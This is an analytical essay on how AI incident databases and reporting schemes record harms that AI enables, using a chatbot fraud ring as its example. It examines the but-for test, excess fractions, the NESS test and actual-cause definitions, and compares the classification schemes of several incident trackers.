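The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries without relying on manufacturers. In its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), staff at a sample of about 100 hospitals read emergency-department records and code the consumer products involved. The commission weights each case so that the sample represents the whole country. An injury counts even if nobody alleges that the product was defective, so a man who falls off a sound ladder after drinking is recorded as a ladder injury.

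A sample like this includes injuries too ordinary for newspapers to report. However, the coders can only record a product if somebody wrote it down. That is easy with a ladder, but an AI version would miss cases where nobody mentioned AI, as the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI does.

Gun tracing is the closest parallel to enabling harm, because a gun helps a murderer by working as intended. Police who recover a gun can send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which traces it from the manufacturer or importer through the dealers to the first retail buyer. Police request a trace to learn how the gun got to the person who had it, not to report a defect. Many traces together can show which shops' guns tend to be recovered soon after sale.

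The ATF warns that police don't trace every gun used in a crime, and that some guns they trace weren't used in one. Traces are therefore a poor sample of crime guns, though they are useful for investigating sales.

### Choosing a trigger for AI

A trigger based on use works well when someone can tell that the product was present. A car has a log, a hospital note mentions a ladder, and a gun held by police has a serial number. An AI-written scam email has no comparable identifier, so even a trigger with a very low threshold won't produce a report until someone connects the AI provider's logs to the victim's loss.

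A trigger based only on use around the time of the harm would also be far too broad for a general chatbot. If half the adults in a city use one in any given week, about half of its burglars will have used one in the week before a burglary, including those who used it only for something unrelated, such as finding a recipe. A sensible AI trigger would require evidence that someone used the AI in the harmful act, for example to choose the victim or write a message to them.

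The table shows how each kind of trigger would treat the fraud ring.

| Trigger | Would it cover the ring's chatbot? | Typical report of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | No, because the chatbot worked | A fault that is unlikely to hurt anyone |
| Contribution | Yes, if the reporter thinks the chatbot may have been a factor | A death that turns out to be unrelated |
| Suspicion, with the cause graded later | Yes, even if the grade never rises above "possible" | A wave of weak cases after a news story |
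| Use in the act | Yes, once someone has linked the chatbot to the theft | A theft in which the chatbot only fixed a typo |

The approach used for medicines seems the most promising for enabling harms, because the person reporting a case doesn't have to determine what would have happened without the AI. Its main drawback is the work of sorting weak reports from strong ones. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can flood a reporting system. Requiring a minimum level of harm would help, but it should probably be much lower than California's if the aim is to learn about ordinary crime.

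Vague thresholds and badly drafted exceptions can also leave incidents unreported. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their data breach reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. California's exclusion of risks from publicly available information could create a similar loophole for AI developers.

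It also matters who can report. Of European consumers who reported a problem with a product, 81 per cent told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and only 10 per cent told a government agency. Victims of the ring would presumably go to their bank, and a reporting scheme aimed only at AI providers would leave the bank out. By contrast, US records of aircraft collisions with wildlife combine one main reporting system with at least 10 others, and capture an estimated 91 per cent of the collisions involving commercial aircraft.

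Voluntary reporting could help with near misses and minor harms, but it depends on trust. NASA's confidential scheme for aviation has received over two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and, with some exceptions, regulators can't use the reports to punish people. A similar scheme for US railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

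Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers users engaging in "illegal activities" with its service must take action against them, keep the records and report to the authorities, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This would cover the fraud ring as soon as the provider noticed what it was doing, even if nobody had yet identified a victim. It would also cover much that doesn't belong in most incident databases, since illegal activities in China include many kinds of political speech.

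## Why the but-for test rejects many enabling harms

Even after someone has linked a fraud to a chatbot, an editor may have to leave it out of the database if it would have happened without the AI. Atherton and McGregor use this but-for test, as does the European Commission.

A database editor can't observe whether a particular harm would have happened without AI, and so has to judge what is probable. An enabling harm would often probably have happened anyway, even when AI has greatly increased the total number of such harms.

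### How 600 extra frauds can leave no record

Imagine a country with 1,000 frauds a month. Chatbots then make it cheaper to write to victims, and the number rises to 1,600. If nothing else has changed, AI has added 600 frauds a month. (Estimating the 1,000 is hard in practice, but assume for now that everyone knows it.)

An editor gets the 1,600 case files one at a time, and they all look alike. The probability that any one of them is among the extra 600 is

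600 / 1,600 = 37.5%

This is the *excess fraction*, the share of present harm that exceeds what would have occurred without AI. It can also be calculated from the *relative risk*, which is how often the harm happens with AI available divided by how often it would happen without AI. Here the relative risk is 1,600 / 1,000 = 1.6, and (1.6 − 1) / 1.6 is again 37.5 per cent.

Each fraud would therefore probably have happened without AI. A strict editor who reviews the files one at a time rejects all 1,600 for this reason, so her database shows no AI-enabled fraud.

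Her answer is right for 1,000 of the 1,600 files, and because the files look alike, she couldn't do better by guessing. But her 600 mistakes all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when somebody adds up the records.

If the number of frauds rises to 2,500 instead, the excess fraction is 1,500 / 2,500, or 60 per cent. Every file then passes the but-for test, so the editor records all 2,500 frauds, which is 1,000 too many. The result switches at a relative risk of 2, where exactly half of the frauds are extra.

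| Frauds a month with AI | Relative risk | Excess fraction | Frauds AI added | Frauds recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.2 | 16.7% | 200 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 | 37.5% | 600 | 0 |
| 1,990 | 1.99 | 49.7% | 990 | 0 |
| 2,010 | 2.01 | 50.2% | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 60.0% | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90.0% | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the number of frauds rises by 20 a month, but the database's count rises from 0 to 2,010. Anyone who saw only the database would think that fraud had surged.

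The test is much more accurate when AI's effect is very large. The fraud ring that went from two victims a week to 20 has a relative risk of 10, so an editor who knew those figures would record all 20 and be wrong about only two. The test is also accurate for harms that hardly existed before AI, because almost none of those cases would have happened without it. It is least accurate for old and common crimes that AI has made moderately more frequent.

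Editors rarely have monthly totals, and Atherton and McGregor offer the but-for question as a practical guide. An editor who judges each story individually will admit many cases that this arithmetic would exclude. But her decision then depends largely on how essential the AI seems in the story, and AI seems much more essential to cloning a voice than to writing an email.

### When editors know which frauds used AI

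Better evidence can rescue some of these cases. Suppose the police seize the criminals' computers and find that 800 of the 1,600 frauds involved a chatbot. If the other 800 would have happened anyway, all 600 extra frauds must be among the 800 that used one. The probability for each of those is

600 / 800 = 75%

The editor now records 800 frauds. That is 200 too many, but much closer to the truth than zero.

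Suppose instead that 1,400 of the frauds involved a chatbot. AI has still added only 600, so the probability that any one of them would not have happened without AI is 600 / 1,400, about 43 per cent, and the editor records none of them. With 600 extra frauds, the cases pass the test only if fewer than 1,200 involved a chatbot.

Wider adoption can therefore remove cases from the database. In January, perhaps 800 frauds involve a chatbot. By December the number is 1,400, because older gangs have started using one for emails they used to write themselves. Those gangs defraud as many people as before, so AI is still adding 600 frauds a month, but its share of the frauds involving a chatbot has fallen from 75% to about 43%, and the database goes from 800 cases to none. A reader could easily conclude that AI fraud had ended, even though more frauds now involve AI.

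This could already be a problem for text. By April 2025, AI was writing about half of the spam in the Columbia study's collection. Once most criminals use chatbots, knowing that a particular criminal used one reveals little about whether he needed it.

### What the totals leave open

The editor can sometimes do better by dividing the files into groups. Suppose that in 300 of the 1,600 frauds, nobody in the gang spoke the victim's language, and that there used to be only 20 such frauds a month. About 93 per cent of this group are extra (280 / 300), so they pass. Of the other 1,300 frauds, only 320 are extra, or about 25 per cent, so they fail. The editor records 300 cases, of which 280 are extra, and misses the other 320 extra frauds.

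The calculation also assumes that nothing else pushed fraud up, such as a recession. Comparing gangs that use chatbots with gangs that don't is no more reliable. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, describes an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, twice as often as non-drinkers. But 8.1 per cent of smokers and about 2 per cent of non-smokers get it, whether or not they drink. The drinkers get ill more often only because more of them smoke. Similarly, gangs with chatbots might defraud twice as many people because the most ambitious gangs were the first to buy chatbots.

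A less obvious assumption is that AI never prevents a fraud. The editor needs the *probability of necessity*, which Tian and Pearl (2013) define in *Probabilities of Causation* as the chance that a harm would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both happened. They prove that it equals the excess fraction if nothing else explains the rise and the cause never prevents the harm in anyone. If the cause does prevent some harm, the excess fraction is only the minimum for this probability, and the maximum is usually 100 per cent.

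For example, banks might use AI filters that stop 300 of the original 1,000 frauds. That leaves 700 of the old frauds, so 900 of the 1,600 must be new. The probability of necessity is then 900 / 1,600, or 56 per cent, and every case passes. The totals are still 1,000 without AI and 1,600 with it, so an editor who sees only the totals can't tell the two situations apart.

AI might also change who the victims are. If a gang picks phone numbers at random, the 1,000 people it would have robbed without AI are mostly not the people it robs now. Each current victim would almost certainly have kept her money without AI, so all 1,600 cases pass the but-for test. But AI has added only 600 victims overall, because nearly 1,000 people who would have been robbed without it escaped.

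Watson and Beckers (2026) work out the extreme case of this in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If an outcome is truly random and there are no hidden factors, the probability of necessity is the chance of escaping the harm without the cause. In a country of a million people with 1,000 frauds a month, that chance is 99.9 per cent. Real fraud is less random, because trusting people with published phone numbers are more likely to be victims with or without AI. When hidden factors like these could be present, Watson and Beckers find that, without further assumptions, the probability of necessity has the same range of possible values as in Tian and Pearl's analysis.

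The probability that any given one of the 1,600 frauds would not have happened without AI could therefore be anywhere from 37.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. An editor who rejects them all is assuming that AI only added victims, and never spared anyone or replaced one victim with another.

### The doubling rule in injury law

Courts faced this problem long before AI. When a worker with cancer sues over a chemical, he has to show that it more likely than not caused his own cancer, but epidemiologists can usually estimate only how much it raises the risk across many people. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, as Tian and Pearl note, because more than half of the cancers among exposed workers are then beyond the number expected without the exposure.

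In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), for instance, a US court excluded expert testimony on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk greater than two, according to the Schachtman Law blog post *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. The UK Supreme Court discussed this rule in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* but didn't need to decide on it. The judges disagreed about it, and Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, don't think they rejected it as a matter of law.

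Some compensation schemes use the same arithmetic. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US National Institutes of Health first estimated a "probability of causation" for radiation cancers in 1985, and how South Korea has used such estimates in compensation cases since 2005. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* applies the method to a Korean radiation oncologist whose work had exposed him to an estimated 6 to 12 millisieverts. A probability above 50 per cent would have indicated that radiation caused his leukaemia.

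The doubling rule has the same effect in cancer cases as in fraud cases. If a chemical raises the risk of a cancer by 60 per cent, every exposed worker loses in court, although the chemical caused at least 37.5 per cent of their cancers. This is arguably tolerable in a court, which has to decide whether one party owes another money, but much harder to defend in a database that people use to estimate how much harm there is.

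A relative risk below 2 doesn't disprove causation, even in court. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, argues that the usual formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. If the relative risk is above 2 and the patient is typical, smoking probably caused the cancer, but a figure below 2 doesn't settle the question by itself. Tian and Pearl likewise call the rule requiring a doubled risk conservative. By the same logic, a database editor could admit a typical case because the relative risk is above 2, but couldn't reject one just because the relative risk is below 2.

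### Harms that AI brings forward

The excess fraction can also be too low because of timing. *Causal models in epidemiology* reports a 1988 argument by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins that the usual formulas miss cases that would have happened eventually but that the exposure made happen sooner. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, they distinguish two kinds of case. In an *etiologic case*, the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, while in an *excess case*, it was necessary for the disease to occur at all before the study ended. Every excess case is also etiologic, but an etiologic case is not excess if the disease would have occurred later in the study anyway.

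*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the difference with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other exposed person and her twin both survive. One in two people has died in each group, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero. Yet the exposure made the exposed man die earlier, so the probability of causation for his death is 100 per cent. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess fraction with the probability of causation, since courts also count a cause that made the harm happen earlier.

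In the fraud example, chatbots might also bring 400 of the original 1,000 frauds forward by a week within the same month. The monthly totals wouldn't change, but AI would be necessary for 1,000 of the 1,600 frauds (62.5 per cent) to happen when they did, counting the 600 extra frauds and these 400.

Some lawyers think this objection is overstated. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues that epidemiologists could calculate the relative risk for specific periods after first exposure, which would reveal diseases that came early. This could work for a drug that a patient starts on a known date, but it would work less well for fraud, because if every fraud happened a week early, the weekly count would jump once and then return to normal.

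I'd be tempted to count a death that comes ten years early, and few people would object.

 A fraud that comes a week early is a weaker candidate, since the victim has lost only a week's use of her money.

### How finely to describe the harm

Timing is one of many details that an editor can include in her description of a harm or leave out, and the choice can decide whether a case passes. Take the customer who sent money to a gang that had cloned his daughter's voice. An editor could describe his loss in at least three ways:

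- A caller with his daughter's voice tricked him out of $5,000 on 3 March.
- A fraudster took his money that spring.
- Somebody in the city lost money to phone fraud that spring.

The case passes the but-for test under the first description, because the gang couldn't have made that call without AI. It may fail under the second, because the gang had his number and might have robbed him with an ordinary story about a hacked account. It certainly fails under the third.

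The wording of both AIID's test ("substantially the same way") and the Commission's ("in its concrete form") suggests that the harm should be described in some detail. This makes a deepfake scam more likely to pass, because a detailed description would naturally mention the fake voice or face. People don't usually describe an email scam by its exact wording, so the same detail doesn't make a scam that used an AI-written email more likely to pass, even if the chatbot was just as important to the gang.

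An editor could fix this by describing the email in equal detail, but then any contribution to the email would pass the test, however small. If a chatbot corrected one typo, "the loss that followed an email with exactly this spelling" wouldn't have happened without that correction.

Halpern (2014) discusses a similar trick in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. It passes if "broken by Suzy's rock" and "broken by Billy's rock" are treated as different outcomes. Halpern thinks this "borders on cheating", because whoever describes the outcome has to know the cause already.

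A sensible compromise would be to describe the harm using the details that matter to the victim, such as how much she lost, when, and how badly she was hurt, and to leave out details that matter only because AI produced them. A cloned voice that got $5,000 from a man who would otherwise have lost $500 made his loss worse. If he would have lost $5,000 to an ordinary phone call the same day, the clone made little difference to him. Some details that AI produced would still count, since the realism of a fake nude image is a large part of what hurts the person in it.

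### When two sources give the same facts

The but-for test has a different problem when more than one source would have been enough to enable a harm. Suppose a violent man looks for his former partner using both a chatbot that can search the web and an ordinary search engine. Both give him her new address, and he goes there and attacks her.

Neither the chatbot nor the search engine passes the but-for test, because the man would still have had the woman's address from the other. Yet he couldn't have found her without at least one of them. Green and colleagues describe the standard legal example, in which two separate fires reach a house at once and either would have destroyed it. They add that with diseases, unlike fires, one can usually say only how likely each exposure was to have been enough to cause the disease. The address is more like the fires, because the man's search history would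 show that both sources gave him the correct address.

Lawyers have an alternative called the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in detail. In Halpern's reading, an event caused a harm if one can find a set of events that

- all actually happened,
- were together enough to produce the harm, and
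- would not have been enough without the event in question.

For the chatbot, the set could be its answer, the man's decision to attack, and the woman being at home. Together these were enough for the attack, but the last two alone were not. The editor can leave the search engine's answer out of this set, even though it also happened. The chatbot therefore passes, and so does the search engine, with its own set. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses a similar idea for disease, describing each way of getting ill as a minimal set of component causes.

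The NESS test also deals with alternatives that the man never used. If he had asked only the chatbot but would have used the search engine without it, the but-for test would still not count the chatbot as a cause. The NESS test considers only sets of actual events, so a search that never took place doesn't stop the chatbot from counting as a cause. It would therefore include many of the enabling harms that the but-for test rejects, including frauds by gangs that could have written their own emails.

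It is hard to decide what counts as "enough". Halpern uses one of Wright's examples, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together still seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the poison caused her death only if she was alive when it took effect. Halpern finds this hard to justify under any obvious meaning of "sufficient", since anyone who drinks the poison ends up dead whether or not they live long enough for it to work.

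Similarly, a chatbot might give the man the address in a message he never opens, because a neighbour has just told him where she lives. A careless editor could include the unopened message in a sufficient set. To avoid this, the editor would need evidence that he relied on the message.

NESS also covers many cases that few people would call AI incidents. If the man used an AI navigation app to drive to the house, the route could also be a necessary element of a sufficient set, as could the phone network and the car's fuel. A typo correction normally wouldn't count, because the rest of the email was enough without it, but almost any AI tool that substantially helped a criminal would.

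### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl try to remove the vagueness by having the editor write down a model first. The model lists the relevant facts as variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. The simplest model of the attack has one variable for the chatbot's answer, one for the search engine's, and one for the attack, which happens if the man gets the address from either.

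The chatbot's answer is then an *actual cause* of the attack if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the answer and the attack happened.
2. One can set some of the other variables so that the attack depends on the answer. Here one supposes that the search engine found nothing. Without the chatbot there is then no attack, and with it there still is one. The attack must also still follow when any of the steps between the answer and the attack are put back to what they really were.
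3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The chatbot answered and the man sneezed" doesn't qualify.

The last part of the second condition rules out Billy as a cause, but only if the model records whose rock hit the bottle. If the model has variables only for the throws and the broken bottle, both children count as causes. To test Billy's throw in the fuller model, we can suppose that Suzy never threw, but we must still treat Billy's rock as a miss, because it actually missed. The bottle then survives even though Billy threw. Similarly, if a model records which messages the man read, the chatbot's unopened answer would not count as a cause.

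The result depends on the causal model, which Halpern regards as an advantage. After a drunk teenager dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician can reasonably look for different causes, because they can change different things. This is less of an advantage for a database, because two editors using different models could reach opposite decisions about the same case. The editors would at least have to publish their models.

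Another of Wright's examples, which Halpern analyses, shows that a small difference between models can change what counts as a cause. One defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. In an AI version, a person might write 15 fake complaints about a shop and a chatbot 13, when 14 are enough for a website to suspend the shop. If the person could only have written all 15 or none, the chatbot isn't a cause, because its 13 complaints never make the difference. If he could have written just four, the chatbot is a cause, because those four would have led to a suspension only when added to the chatbot's 13. The editor therefore has to know what the person could have done as well as what he did.

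### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition still gives a yes-or-no answer. If 11 people vote for a candidate and nobody votes against, all 11 count as causes of the victory, exactly as they would if each vote had been decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore add a *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. After an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any of the remaining six was decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

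Applied to the attack, the formula gives the chatbot these scores:

| How the man got the address | k | Chatbot's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot could have given it to him | 0 | 1 |
| The chatbot and the search engine each gave it to him | 1 | 1/2 |
| The chatbot and five other sources each gave it to him | 5 | 1/6 |
| The chatbot gave the street and the search engine the house number, and he needed both | 0 | 1 |
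| He asked only the chatbot, but would have used the search engine if it had refused | 0 or 1 | 1 or 1/2 |

The score distinguishes a chatbot he needed from one that only repeated what five other sources told him, while keeping both in the record. The last row is less satisfactory because its score depends on which imaginary situations the model allows. If the model allows the possibility that he never gets round to the search, no other fact has to change and the chatbot gets 1. If the editor finds that unrealistic, she first has to change his willingness to search, and the chatbot gets 1/2. Halpern reports the same ambiguity for Suzy, whose degree is also either 1 or 1/2.

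Neither score measures how much the chatbot helped. The chatbot's degree would be the same whether the man would have needed ten more seconds or ten more weeks to find the address with a search engine. The degree is therefore a poor substitute for *uplift*, the measured gain from using AI instead of the next-best means.

The formula also ignores how large each contribution was. In a variant of the election, one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, while another controls a single vote. Halpern points out that if both support the winner, the second voter still gets a score of 1/2. He concedes that the definition is naive and suggests weighting the variables or counting how many different changes would make someone decisive.

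*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the related criticism that the formula depends only on the smallest set of changes, not on how many such sets a party belongs to. Suppose the chatbot gave the man the full address, while a friend told him the street and a parcel label showed the house number. Stopping him would require removing the chatbot's answer and at least one of the other two clues. The formula assigns 1/2 to all three sources, even though the chatbot is in every set that would stop him and each of the others is in only some.

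The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule removes the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often removing each one stops the attack. This gives the chatbot 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, which seems fairer. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* suggests the same rule for dividing responsibility for a worker's illness between his job and the rest of his life. However, the rule needs a reliable model of how the sources combine, and most incident reports don't contain enough information to build one.

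Chockler and Halpern also account for uncertainty with a *degree of blame*, or expected responsibility. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Since each has a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

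A database could apply this averaging to the plain but-for question for the 1,600 frauds. Under the original assumptions, AI was necessary for 600 of them, so each file would count as 0.375 of an AI-enabled fraud. If the police found that 800 of the frauds involved a chatbot, each of those would count as 0.75, and if they found 1,400, each would count as about 0.43. The total would be 600 in all three cases. Averaging removes both the sudden jump at a relative risk of 2 and the odd effect of wider adoption. But an editor can't work out these weights from the case files alone, because she also needs to know how many frauds there would have been without AI.

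## How databases classify causes, and what their counts show

Suppose the fraud ring has gone on trial and an editor has recorded its whole operation as one incident. Someone then has to label the record so that researchers can find and count it. The labels determine whether they count the incident as a malfunction, a misuse, or a fraud in which AI's role is unclear.

The harm is easy to label because the victims lost money, but the cause is harder. AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues think several schemes can be useful together because coders use them to answer different questions, but this works only if people reading a chart know which question the coder was answering.

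### Labels for technical failures

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Coders first label the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition. They then label its technology, such as a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most chatbots), and finally the technical failures that led to the harm. News stories rarely contain such details, so coders also draw on similar incidents and expert knowledge, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, coders identified an average of 3.78 technical failures per incident and marked slightly more than half of all labels as "potential".

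A coder can easily fill in the goal and technology fields for the ring's chatbot. But the chatbot wrote a polite email about a bank account, which is not a technical failure, so the coder must either leave the failure field empty or choose the nearest option on the list. The most common known failures on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page are generalisation failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and "misinformation generation hazard" (36). A coder in a hurry might pick the last of these for the ring. An engineer who found the record would then look for a technical fault that the chatbot didn't have.

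Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had the same problem in its first scheme, which it applied to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists three possible causes within the AI system:

- *specification*, when the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator really wanted
- *robustness*, when it operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs
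- *assurance*, when nobody could adequately monitor or control it

The ring operated the chatbot and got what it wanted. A coder could stretch "specification" to cover this case, since the designers didn't want to help thieves, or could choose "unknown". But a reader would probably take "unknown" to mean that there was a fault and nobody had found it.

### A direct link to the AI's behaviour

CSET's second scheme depends less on faults. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as harm, or potential harm, to a person or thing that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. "Direct" means something different here than in *direct harm*, because people can act between the AI's output and the loss. The coder needs a clear chain of events from the output to the loss, and must judge that "the harm would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". An AI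 system doesn't meet this test just because it was part of a larger system that did damage.

This is the but-for test again, and it has the same problem. The causal link holds for 18 of the ring's 20 weekly victims, but nobody knows which ones.

CSET's coders work from a form with looser wording than the published definition. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the answer is "yes" if the harm *may* not have occurred had the technology acted differently. If the chatbot had refused to write the emails, any given victim may have kept her money, so the answer for the whole operation is "yes". A coder who followed the published definition strictly could answer "no" on the same facts.

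The form also allows "maybe" when the link is unclear, which would be the accurate answer for many enabling harms. It sensibly classes scam emails as "detrimental content", which is often harmless in itself but can lead to a loss. This separates the AI's output from the damage somebody did with it. Problems arise when a researcher keeps only the incidents with a clear "yes" and discards the rest.

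Filtering by CSET's definition changes the mix of incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how many coded incidents from each sector meet the definition: 14 of 16 in law enforcement, 21 of 28 in transport, 19 of 35 in arts and entertainment, and 6 of 15 in education. The charts don't show why the others failed to meet it. Some may have involved no harm or no AI, rather than a doubtful link between the two. Even so, law enforcement and transport make up a larger share of the incidents that meet the definition than of the database as a whole.

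### Choosing a main cause

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses two schemes from MIT's catalogue of AI risks. One sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The ring belongs under "malicious actors", in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. That label is accurate but doesn't record what the chatbot contributed. The other scheme classifies causes, with one label each for entity, intent and timing.

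Timing is simple to classify because the ring used a chatbot already on the market. Intent is fairly simple too. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines an intentional outcome as one that somebody expected while pursuing a goal, and the ring expected to rob people.

The entity label is the difficult one, because the coder has to decide whether the main cause was a human or an AI. The definition of an AI cause includes "generating harmful content", and the definition of a human cause includes improper use of an AI system. The ring used a chatbot improperly to generate harmful content, so either label would be defensible, but the count would record only one of the two causes.

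An older set of MIT labels shows that this matters in practice. Of 988 incidents, 416 were labelled "intentional", but only 281 had a human as the main cause and eight had "other". At least 127 of the intentional incidents must therefore have had an AI as the main cause. In many of these, a person probably meant to do harm and the AI produced the content, since it is unlikely that AI systems themselves intended harm in so many cases. A researcher who looked for misuse by searching for human causes would miss these incidents.

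The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Instead of choosing a single category within each scheme, as they must now, coders could score how relevant every category is. The ring might then score high for both human and AI causes, and a chart could show the overlap.

### Six mechanisms of harm

The most useful scheme for enabling harms is probably CSET's newest. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents by how the harm came about, and allows more than one answer:

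| Mechanism | What happened | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | Yes |
| AI misuse | A user turned an ordinary system to harm against the developer's intentions | Yes |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone used a cyberattack to change how the system behaved | Yes |
| AI failure | The system made an error, malfunctioned or was biased | No |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system didn't catch a problem | No |
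| Integration harm | A working system had bad side effects in the setting where someone deployed it | No |

The ring's case is misuse if it used a general chatbot, and harm by design if it bought a model that criminals had built for writing scams. Victims wouldn't notice the difference, but it matters for preventing the next fraud because only the second developer meant to help criminals.

The case of the debt collector who used a chatbot in good faith would count as integration harm. Hoffmann's own examples include ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that the Chicago police adopted in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Because officers were spending time on these dispatches, they took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest anyone when they got there.

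Enabling harms therefore fall under at least three of the six mechanisms, but a count of "misuse" covers only one. The next table shows how each scheme would classify the ring.

| Scheme | Likely label for the ring | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | A chatbot with no failure, or with the nearest one on the list | The criminals |
| CSET's harm framework | Direct link: yes, no or maybe | Which victims would have lost their money anyway |
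| MIT, causes | Intentional, after deployment, and either human or AI | The half of the explanation that the coder didn't choose |
| MIT, domains | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | What the chatbot did for the ring |
| CSET's six mechanisms | Misuse, or harm by design | How much the chatbot added |

None of these labels would show that the ring went from two victims a week to 20.

### When only the nearest failure counts

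In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm, and left any others out of their totals.

In one of their cases, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudify" app to make fake nude images of their classmates from ordinary photographs. The researchers classify the primary failure as malicious use. They also note that the app placed no restriction on depicting identifiable minors, but their counts don't include this. A regulator who read only the charts would therefore learn about the students' behaviour but not about the app's design.

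The same rule can also leave out what people did. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The primary failure is the system's unreliability. Nobody was required to check the alert before armed police responded, but this is again a contributing failure and is missing from the totals.

The rule scatters similar harms across different categories. Of the 447 incidents in which someone sexualised or sexually exploited a child, only 100 have malicious use as their primary failure. Another 138 are violations of contextual norms, meaning the system broke the expectations of the setting where people used it, and 78 are breaches of regulation or governance rules. A search for malicious use would find 22 per cent of these incidents. Jiao and colleagues make this point and argue that controls on misuse alone would miss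 most of the problem.

An enabling harm has by definition at least two contributors, the AI and the intervening actor, so a database that records only the nearest failure can't fully describe it. The one advantage of recording a single failure is that the totals add up to the number of incidents, which makes them easier to chart.

### Do the records mostly show malfunctions?

In 2021 the usual claim about AI incident databases was fair, at least for the 100 incidents CSET had coded. Coders classed 72 as accidents, in which the system had behaved unexpectedly, only four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

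More recent counts seem to conflict. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled AIID incidents to AI failures, by far the most common mechanism. She concludes that most incidents arise unintentionally. The MIT AI Risk Repository, however, reports that its tracker labels about half of all AIID incidents as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest domain, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos.

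Both counts describe the same database, and they are closer than they look.

AI failure is the largest category in Hoffmann's sample, with 89 incidents, or 44.5 per cent. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so AI failure is not clearly a majority. Some of the 89 incidents also involve other mechanisms.

In another 48 incidents, or 24 per cent of the sample, Hoffmann couldn't determine whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. Someone meant to do harm either way, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the claim about malfunctions. Counting only the confirmed cases of misuse, harm by design and attack would seriously underestimate how much deliberate harm the database records.

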